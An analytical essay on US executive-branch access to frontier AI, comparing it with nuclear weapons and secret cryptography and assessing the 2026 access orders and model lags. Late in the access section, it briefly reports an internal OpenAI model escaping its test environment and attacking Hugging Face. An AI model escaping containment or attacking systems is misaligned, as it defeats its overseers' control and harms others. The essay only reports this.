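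For most of this period, the number of people available to read intercepts limited surveillance more than the law did. At the East Coast listening post that monitored calls for the narcotics bureau, operators sent fewer than 10 percent of the calls they intercepted to headquarters, which passed on fewer than 10 percent of those. After 2001, the CIA had cleared too few working-level analysts to make full use of what the NSA sent it, and those analysts were busy with other work. AI that can read and summarize intercepts would remove much of that limit, even if the antennas and the law stayed the same.

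## Were nuclear weapons or secret cryptography closer precedents?

Spy satellites and intercepts gave presidents information, but acting on it still required money, votes and other people's cooperation. Nuclear weapons and secret cryptography are harder to distinguish from frontier AI. Nuclear weapons let one person start a war in minutes. Cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, was broadly applicable knowledge that governments tried to keep from everyone else.

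### One person's decision

In a talk on his book *Bomb Power*, the historian Garry Wills (2010) argued that the bomb permanently changed the presidency. Presidents had taken emergency powers in earlier wars and mostly given them up afterward. After 1945 they kept them, because they now had a weapon to guard, hide and be ready to use. The president alone could order a nuclear attack, on the grounds that there would be no time to consult anyone if the Soviet Union attacked or was about to.

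Wills thinks this power spread to decisions that had little to do with the bomb. In 1950 Congress would readily have approved the war in Korea, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson told Truman not to ask, because asking would weaken the president's claim to act instantly. Secrecy spread too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that economic sanctions should have longer to work. As Wills tells it, Secretary of State James Baker replied the next day that Crowe no longer had a clearance and could not read the cables, so his opinion was worthless.

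Elaine Scarry, the Harvard professor who wrote *Thermonuclear Monarchy*, goes further, arguing that nuclear weapons and democracy cannot coexist. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) sets out her reasoning. The Constitution put two checks on war: Congress had to declare it, and then large numbers of citizens had to be willing to fight it. Soldiers were not always willing, and Scarry cites the 250,000 who deserted from the Confederate army. Nuclear weapons remove both checks because they let a handful of people kill millions. She adds that Congress has not formally declared war since the bomb was invented.

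That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems. By Scarry's own count, Congress has declared only five wars in the country's history, and presidents sent troops abroad without declarations long before 1945. Congress also voted to authorize several later wars, including those in Afghanistan and Iraq, without declaring them. John Coffey (2011), reviewing Wills's book, objects that Wills explains everything by a single cause, and quotes Alexander Hamilton's remark that war by its nature enlarges the executive at the legislature's expense. The Cold War also brought a large permanent army, foreign bases and alliances, any of which could have strengthened presidents without the bomb.

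The argument is much stronger for the launch decision. A missile can cross the world in about half an hour, which is too little time for Congress to debate and vote. More committees, staff and hearings would not help, so for retaliation the bomb did make a difference in kind.

But a president considering first use of nuclear weapons usually has time to ask Congress. DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* describes bills introduced in 2017 that would have required a declaration of war before any first use. That November, a congressional committee considered limiting the president's power to use the weapons, which no committee had done in more than forty years. In a *Book Review* of Wills, George Perkovich (2010) accepted that the bomb poses profound challenges to constitutional government, but thought that the end of the Cold War left room for a more deliberative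 process that did not rely on the executive alone. Congress lost its say over first use largely because it did not act.

Secrecy made that easier. Scarry counts nine occasions between 1954 and the Nixon years when presidents considered using nuclear weapons or came close to nuclear war. At the time, the public knew only about the Cuban missile crisis. It learned of the others 30 or 40 years later, about as long as the NSA's telegram program stayed hidden.

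### The bargain of 1946

Congress itself gave the president much of his power over nuclear weapons. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and let the president order it to hand over bombs to the military for any purpose that he "deems necessary in the interest of national defense". *Bomb Power*, a review of Wills in the London Review of Books, calls this authority unsupervised. It quotes Vice President Cheney, who said in 2008 that a president could launch a devastating attack without checking with Congress or the courts.

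The Act also created a near-total government monopoly. The commission owned all fissionable material, such as the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs, and every plant that could produce enough for a weapon. The Act classed all data on making or using atomic weapons as "restricted data" until the commission released it. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

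In return, Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The wartime Manhattan Project may have been the model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004). The project's money was hidden in other agencies' budgets, but the chairmen of four congressional committees handled the requests and knew about the program, so Wills and Aschenbrenner are slightly wrong to say that Congress knew nothing about it.

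Scholars have called the Joint Committee perhaps the most powerful in congressional history. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and from 1954 the Defense Department had to do the same on atomic matters. All bills on atomic energy went to the committee. It had about 20 staff, when the law allowed most committees ten, and it could borrow more from the agencies it oversaw. From 1951 it also had a form of legislative veto, because the commission had to give it 30 days to review any plan to share restricted data with another country. If the House and Senate passed different atomic bills, the committee's members negotiated the compromise.

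One observer credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and nearly all the progress in civilian nuclear power. The committee could also discipline officials. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission under Eisenhower, withheld information, arguing that his advice to the president was confidential. After a long fight with the committee, he declined another term. The senators confirmed his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their views on how to run the commission. McCone later sided with them even against the president's budget.

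But the committee did more to promote nuclear weapons than to restrain anyone. Its members believed in nuclear power and often pushed a cautious commission to expand. They also kept information from the rest of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington, who spent 18 years on the Armed Services Committee, did not know how many atomic weapons the military had, or where they were, until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971. He was then shocked by how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear submarine program, had within the committee. Congress had a large share of control over the bomb's development, but the president kept control over its use.

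Congress abolished the committee itself. By the 1970s many members were worried about reactor safety, and critics objected that one commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, and other committees began to take over the Joint Committee's work. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause portrayed the Joint Committee as a "huckster" for the industry. The law that abolished it, which President Carter signed on September 20, 1977, gave its rights to information to ordinary committees (U.S. Congress, 1977).

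This history partly supports the continuity view. A legislature with full information, its own experts and control of the money overcame an enormous technical gap. Yet Congress wrote the same promise, "fully and currently informed", into the founding rules of both intelligence committees in the 1970s, and that promise did little for the members who heard about warrantless wiretapping after 2001. The Joint Committee mostly wanted what the commission wanted, which must have made sharing secrets easier. The committee also had a veto that a new one could not have, because the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in 1983.

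### Why the bomb was little use in Washington

According to Harvard Magazine, Nixon told the press during the 1974 impeachment proceedings that he could pick up the telephone in his office and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. He resigned that August. He could not have used that power against the House of Representatives without destroying the capital he governed from, and nobody would have believed a threat to do so. A bomb is also no help in finding a senator's weak point, drafting a legal argument or changing voters' minds. And a launch order needs officers to relay it and crews to carry it out, who would be least likely to obey if the target were an American city.

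Truman had hundreds of atomic weapons in 1952, but he still gave the steel mills back after the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of them.

The institutions around the bomb were more useful domestically than the bomb itself. Baker used a security clearance to dismiss Crowe, and in 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first bombs. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. But an administration can use clearances this way with any secret technology, including satellites, so this part of Wills's argument does not show that the bomb was special.

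### Mathematics as a state secret

The bomb needed uranium and factories. An idea needs neither, which makes it harder to keep.

Governments had an early lead in computing as well as in codes. By early 1944, British codebreakers were using Colossus, an electronic computing machine, to help break German messages, and Britain kept the machine secret until the 1970s. That secrecy did not hold back the technology for long. The US Army showed its own electronic computer, ENIAC, to the public in February 1946, and companies were selling computers by 1951.

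Cryptography stayed closed for longer. Before the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that in theory they did not. He had read a wartime telephone company report describing a scheme in which the person receiving a call hides it by adding noise to the line, then subtracts the noise. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the more general idea came to him in bed one night.

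In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks made the idea practical with a method in which the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and gives out only the product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding it requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product.

Malcolm Williamson found a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key in public. They both know a number x and a large number q, and they keep only the remainder after dividing each result by q. One person picks a secret number a and sends xᵃ. The other picks a secret number b and sends xᵇ. Each then raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, and both arrive at xᵃᵇ. An eavesdropper sees xᵃ and xᵇ but has no practical way to work out a, b or the key.

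Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who worked outside government, proposed the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976. In November they published a method almost identical to Williamson's. By April 1977, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a method closely related to Cocks's. Public-key cryptography now protects most purchases and banking on the internet. GCHQ disclosed its earlier work only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Diffie has accepted that the British invented the technique in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

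Patrick Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the NSA, describes the alarm inside the agency. An October 1976 memorandum concluded that the secret was out. Three years later an NSA mathematician predicted that the agency's technical advantage "will certainly be eroded" as outsiders found and spread ideas it had thought were its own. The agency quarreled with academics over whether they could publish without its consent.

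Another secret lasted much longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The resulting design became a national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. By 1974 the IBM team knew about a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows the difference between them. Each step mixes the same secret key into both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference. Some differences are then more likely than others to appear in the output, and with enough pairs the attacker can deduce the key.

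In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith explains that he and the other IBM designers strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, they did not publish their reasons, because that would have revealed the technique and weakened the American advantage over other countries. Academics rediscovered the technique and began publishing it in 1990. Two of them, Biham and Shamir, write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) that the IBM team had kept silent for 18 years. They asked Coppersmith whether this was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, and he would not tell them.

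| Idea | Known in secret | Public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6 years |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | November 1973 | April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Written up August 1976, found earlier | November 1976 | At least 3 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

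Commercial demand probably explains much of the difference. Strangers on computer networks needed a way to exchange keys, and Diffie and Hellman offered their idea as a solution. Far fewer businesses needed a way to break codes. But demand did not always work against secrecy. A bank's request led IBM to differential cryptanalysis, which the company then helped to keep secret.

Money still gave governments an advantage after the ideas became public. According to Biham and Shamir, Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips could break DES in about a day by trying every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke DES in under three days. Bomgardner points out that the NSA carried on successfully without its monopoly, though his account is the agency's own.

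This history is only a partial precedent for a general-purpose tool. The mathematics has very wide uses, but GCHQ and the NSA used it for codes, and companies found most of the other uses after it became public. Early computers had a wider range of uses, and governments had exclusive access to them for even less time.

### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

Most people who compare AI to nuclear weapons, and most of their critics, are thinking about rivalry between states. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is far more general than nuclear technology, that nobody can withhold its inputs as governments withhold uranium, and that its strategic value grows gradually. These objections have different implications when the rivalry is between the executive and Congress.

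Arms control is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because states cannot lock up something that every business uses. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that AI has no equivalent of the line between a reactor and a bomb program, since the same system can write business emails or propaganda. Within one government, though, the nuclear comparison understates the danger, because AI's many uses strengthen the executive. Nixon's nuclear arsenal did not help him against Congress because it had only one use, whereas a model that drafts, searches and persuades could be used in almost any dispute with a legislature.

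The critics disagree about how well governments can control the inputs to AI. AI Frontiers says advanced chips are a poor substitute for uranium, because smugglers get them past export controls and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Klyman and Piliero think chips are a finite physical input and that governments can restrict who builds the largest models, though hardly anyone can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it.

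Congress would buy access from American companies rather than smuggle chips or build its own model, as China might. The executive can pressure those companies or classify what they make, so an administration could keep a capability from a Senate committee even if it failed to keep it from a foreign rival. But Congress, unlike a foreign rival, can write the law on who gets access, as it did for the whole field of atomic energy in 1946.

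If AI's value grows gradually, a president with slightly better AI than everyone else can do only slightly more than they can, which favors the view that AI is continuous with earlier classified technologies. But gradual growth may also give Congress no warning as clear as Hiroshima. Senators introduced the first atomic energy proposals a month after the bombing, and the Atomic Energy Act became law within a year.

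The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, but doubts that anything similar would reveal a rival's superintelligence. Congress would have the same trouble detecting a model inside its own government. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

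Nuclear weapons were different in kind from earlier technologies, but their uses were narrow. Secret mathematics and computing are the precedent for a technology with broad uses, though the monopoly on them did not last. No administration has kept a tool as broad as frontier AI to itself for years. Whether one could do that now depends on how much access the executive really has and how quickly everyone else gets the same models.

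## How exclusive is the executive's access today, and how long could it last?

As of December 2026, the executive branch gets early use of some frontier models but, as far as outsiders can tell, has none of its own. Private companies build the models, so their employees use each one before any official does. In the publicly known cases from 2026, private organizations had access at about the same time as the government. The executive's power over everyone else's access was more unusual. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, and the one that had been on public sale returned after 19 days.

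### What the June order provides

Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mostly concerns the defense of computer networks, but Section 3 deals with new AI models. That section gave the government 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test how well AI models can hack.

The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must first consult other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose. Taking part is voluntary, and under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes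 a mandatory license or permit for new models.

The 30 days end when other trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before the public, so a Senate committee that is not a partner could wait much longer than a month. The order does not name Congress or the courts as possible partners, though it does not rule them out.

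Only a model's hacking ability triggers government access, but the agency that receives the model also gets its ability to search documents, draft regulations and plan operations. The order makes access subject to requirements on "use" but does not specify them, so the public text leaves unclear whether officials may only test the model during those 30 days or may also use it for other work.

Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Service also notes that the government had early access before 2026. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, their major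 new models before and after public release. Under the order, an intelligence agency decides which models are covered.

The Service notes gaps in the voluntary design: developers could decline to take part, the government might define covered models narrowly, and the review might be too short to find the risks. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the order's benchmark "scaffolding" for mandatory review, since a government that can measure when a model is dangerous has most of what it needs to block one.

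The disclaimer of licensing applies only to Section 3, and a later section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. These include the Commerce Department's power to control exports, which it used against Anthropic ten days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a stark contradiction of the order. It did contradict the spirit of the order, but the text had preserved the department's power to do it.

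### A finished framework that stayed secret

A framework due by August 1 was supposed to provide the details. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on August 3 that the framework was finished. According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

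In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that big companies had been able to read the framework, that open-source developers had largely missed the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the document published. By then, federal agencies had already been sued over the secrecy, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

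In mid-October, when the framework was still unpublished, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, says that several senators had written to the administration to ask about the framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information. An AI company may therefore know more about the executive's early access than the senators who oversee the agencies involved.

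Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which models the agency used or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model to test classified networks. Running a copy would bring the agency much closer to having custody of the model than using a company's service would.

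The White House had told developers that month that the testing program would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Secret early access to an open-weight model would end when its developer published the model.

### Who had which model in 2026

Anthropic itself first restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind much of this policy. In April the company announced that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software, and withheld it from the public. *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Despite Pentagon's 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organizations. Anthropic named only 12 of them. A source told reporters that the NSA was one of the others, and the NSA's British counterparts had access through their country's AI Security Institute. But for a time CISA,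 the main defender of American civilian networks, reportedly did not have the model.

The NSA got the model while its parent, the Defense Department, was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's limits on military use. According to Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), about six Anthropic engineers worked at the agency to help it use the model. Defense One, citing The New York Times, says the agency used the model to test the defenses of American military networks and assessed how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

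Congress heard about some of this, but not reliably. In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems in only hours. According to Defense One (2026), The Economist's defense editor later wrote that a US official said Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of an exercise to test internal networks. Either Warner misunderstood, or an official was playing down what he had been told. Warner is one of the best-informed people in Congress on intelligence, but he was still relying on a briefing, much as members did after 2001.

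On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, to the general public. It had filters meant to block dangerous requests, which Leicht says the company had to explain to the administration over several rounds of negotiation. On June 12 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Export controls normally stop sensitive technology from going abroad, but these also cut off Americans' access to Fable 5.

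They also hurt the executive, since parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5. According to Stratfor, Anthropic said on June 26 that Commerce had cleared it to supply Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organizations. Both models returned on July 1.

OpenAI had planned a general release of its GPT-5.6 models. On June 26, at the government's request, it instead announced a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and said it had told the government who the partners were. According to Stratfor, the company added that it did not want the government to decide access this way permanently. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The public release came in July, but federal customers could not use the models through OpenAI's government-approved service until August. Staff at ordinary federal agencies may therefore have gained access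 to GPT-5.6 at work later than the public did.

| Dates in 2026 | Model | Who had access outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Mythos Preview | About 40 organizations, reportedly including the NSA; British agencies |
| June 9–12 | Fable 5 | Any customer |
| June 12–July 1 | Fable 5 | No customers |
| June 12–26 | Mythos 5 | Parts of the NSA lost it; no public list shows who kept it |
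| June 26–July 1 | Mythos 5 | A small set of organizations that the Commerce Department approved |
| From June 26 | GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners known to the government |
| July | GPT-5.6 | The public |
| August | GPT-5.6 | Federal customers of OpenAI's government-approved service |

The executive never had exclusive access to a model in these episodes. OpenAI said it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities for the government before June 26, but that could mean a demonstration rather than a period of use. The developers always had their models first, and they may also have had better ones, since companies keep some models for internal use. Leicht mentions an internal OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Any danger from exclusive access to frontier AI therefore currently applies to AI companies.

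Even so, the administration had learned that it could make two rival companies hold back their best products in one month, without a new law. Critics from different camps described this similarly. The Center for American Progress called it de facto licensing. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI policy, used almost the same phrase in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), and added that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy", made one company at a time.

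A government that helps choose who gets early access could favor its political allies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had, because the rules are secret and there is no complete public list of partners.

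### A head start without custody

So far the executive has had only short head starts over most of the public, and only in using the models. Unlike a monopoly, which lasts until somebody breaks it, a head start ends on its own, because the developer eventually releases the model or others build one as good.

Custody would be harder to take away. If the NSA had held a copy of Mythos 5 on its own machines, a dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department would have been much less likely to interrupt its work. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were short of the best chips in May, partly because they had not budgeted for the buildings to house them. They ran their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud. Running a model on a classified cloud falls between use and custody. The developer may not see what officials do with the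 model, but the officials still depend on contractors for the machines and probably for new versions.

Officials told the Inquirer that a new AI contract would also set a legal limit by barring use of the model on Americans' data, and that the White House wanted the same terms for other companies. It is unclear who outside the executive could check whether an agency complied.

Nothing public suggests that the executive has development control. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its listing *Our latest work* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its *Trends in AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build, and that the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year. If both figures hold, by the time a government that began building today opened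 its data center, frontier training runs would use about 30 times as much computing power as they do now. To get development control soon, a president would have to take over a company's project or direct it from outside.

### How far behind everyone else is

Other American companies catch up fastest. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability from Mythos Preview and, close behind it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the administration can restrict the companies behind both models, as it did in June. Open-weight models are a better measure of what would remain available under such restrictions, because most of the leading ones are Chinese and nobody can recall them after release.

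Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag for hacking. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

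AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar range in July. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up in its tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

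These figures probably understate the wait. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, which may explain the difference.

The usual method also looks backward, measuring how long ago closed models last had the score that open ones have now. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were on average eight points behind on its index of general ability, while the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that speed, open-weight models would need almost seven months to reach the level closed models already had, although they trailed by only four months by the usual method.

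Even a model half a year behind can do serious work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A congressional office would have to be comfortable using a Chinese model, but it could run one on its own machines without asking the White House or an AI company.

### What a month is worth

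Epoch AI's price figures offer another way to judge a head start. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) estimated that the cost of achieving a given score on five sets of tests fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The tests covered mathematics, science and games such as chess.

Suppose an agency gets a new model early, and the model does the same work as those already on sale, at the price everyone else will pay when it is released. With a lead of t years, the agency's cost advantage is a factor of 13^t. For a one-month lead, that is 13^(1/12), or about 1.24. Work that costs the agency $100,000 would then cost a Senate committee about $124,000 with the models already on sale. If the agency's lead were a year, the committee would pay $1.3 million.

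The 13-fold figure may be too high for this purpose. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year from a large set of past and current prices. The table shows what a lead is worth at each rate.

| Lead | Price falls 5-fold a year | Price falls 10-fold a year | Price falls 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
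| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 2.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 year | 5 | 10 | 13 |

On any of these estimates, a one-month lead is a modest advantage that Congress could offset by spending somewhat more on computing. Open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in the government and Epoch tests. With a lead that long, the executive could do roughly two to four times as much work as Congress for the same money. The executive already has far more money and staff than Congress, so this would widen the gap.

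The calculation applies only to work that both sides can do at some price. If a new model can break into a network that no older model can, the Senate committee cannot buy the same result that month at any price. Dangerous capabilities may well arrive in jumps. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was one such jump, and AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match that ability. Roodman's tests did not cover hacking or persuasion.

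Averages also hide big differences between cases. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts that drop at roughly 725-fold, which works out to about 80-fold a year. On that trend, a month's lead would be worth a factor of 1.44 rather than 1.24.

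Tabarrok, an economist, however, thinks open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than people suppose, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper too. By the same reasoning, a low price for last year's abilities helps Congress, but an executive agency with early access to this year's model may be able to do the same work for even less.

A secret AI model loses value fastest when it stops improving. The Army and the NSA secretly read Americans' telegrams for 30 years, and IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis to themselves for about 16. Both secrets stayed useful because the methods hardly became outdated. But if an agency took custody of today's best model and nobody improved it, public models would do the same work for about 1/169 of the cost in two years, at Epoch's rate. To stay ahead for years, the executive would need either development control or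 the power to stop everyone else from catching up.

### Could a lockdown last?

Leicht expects the executive to try to gradually cut off everyone else's access. In his account, officials first ask companies to involve them, and the companies agree for fear of something worse. He thinks an early look at new models matters mostly because it lets the NSA delay a release without formally blocking it. Officials who see a model four weeks before its release can ask for more tests, or call back on Monday instead of Friday. Next, they discourage open-weight models through procurement rules and quiet pressure on the cloud companies that host them. Finally, a president could use export laws and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to turn a company into something close to a government body.

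Leicht also thinks such a lockdown could be stable. The printing press spread because the states of the time were too weak to prevent it. Modern states are stronger, but they could not stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, which Leicht attributes to how easily the technology escaped their control. Frontier AI needs huge data centers, a steady flow of investment and the government's goodwill, and a state can control all three. The government could also use its own AI to watch for anyone trying to catch up.

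The physical side of this argument is strong. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Nobody can hide a building like that or move it abroad. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. If the US government controlled the largest American sites, few others could replace them.

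But the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Chinese open-weight models are still only months behind. Smugglers also get around the restrictions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they had moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A lockdown also cannot take back what has already been released. It would hold the American public at today's level, plus whatever foreign developers chose to publish, while the executive's models improved.

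The lag might then grow, because open-weight developers have caught up while American companies were selling their best models to almost anyone. Other developers can study those models and train their own on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Under a lockdown they would have much less to copy. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their weights, for commercial reasons or because their government told them to. The figure of four to seven months is a fair estimate of how long a head start lasts under present conditions, but it is not a reliable estimate of how long one would last under a lockdown.

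Ball objected on financial grounds, arguing in remarks quoted by Willison (2026) that AI companies earn their margins in the few months after a model's release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Each week of delay cuts into that period. He added that the companies and their investors are building data centers on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and that nobody spends $100 billion on a data center to serve whichever 100 companies the government allows. He published these remarks on the day OpenAI, his future employer, limited access to GPT-5.6.

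The costs still support his argument. Anthropic's computing bill was close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, and if a lockdown cut off its customers, somebody else would have to pay. Leicht partly agrees, writing that the government has to keep the leading companies afloat or lose both its strategic edge and the stock market rally. This mutual dependence pushes the companies to obey the government, but it also discourages the government from ruining them.

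Events since June fit Ball's argument at least as well as Leicht's. The controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted about two. By November, Epoch AI was testing their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own office work. Leicht would answer that something remains in place each time the executive retreats, and the secret framework is a good example.

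The government could replace the lost customers itself, but only with money that Congress appropriated. Congress would therefore have a say in a full lockdown, as it did in the Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly.

A partial lockdown would not need such a vote. The executive would get each new model first, and the companies would sell it to everyone else some months later, so customers would still fund the research. Competition would limit the delay, because an American model held back for longer than open-weight models take to catch up would be no better at release than one customers could download for free. At present, that would limit the executive's lead to perhaps four to seven months on each model. To extend it, an administration would have to keep Americans from using foreign models as well, including those already on their own computers.

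## Does general-purpose cognitive labor give a broader advantage than a secret sensor?

A spy satellite supplies one input to a decision. People still have to interpret its photographs, write the memo, draft the order and defend it in public. A general-purpose AI model can do part of each of those jobs, for the Department of Education as well as for the CIA, so it is a much broader tool than any sensor. But AI that anyone can buy already provides most of that breadth. Exclusive access adds only the difference between the newest model and those on sale, which are usually a few months older.

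Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, give two reasons to take that difference seriously. They wrote the paper for OpenAI about rivalry between countries, but the reasons also apply within one government. First, general advances have often shifted the balance of power more than any single weapon. The marine chronometer, a clock built for merchant ships, let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. Second, AI models have tended to get better at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so whoever is first to one important ability may be first to many. Improving a camera does not bring similar gains in unrelated work such as law.

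The improvement is somewhat uneven across tasks, however. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable led 167 to 164. An administration with exclusive access to Astra could still have had a worse model for programming than a congressional office that subscribed to Fable.

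### A fight over withheld money

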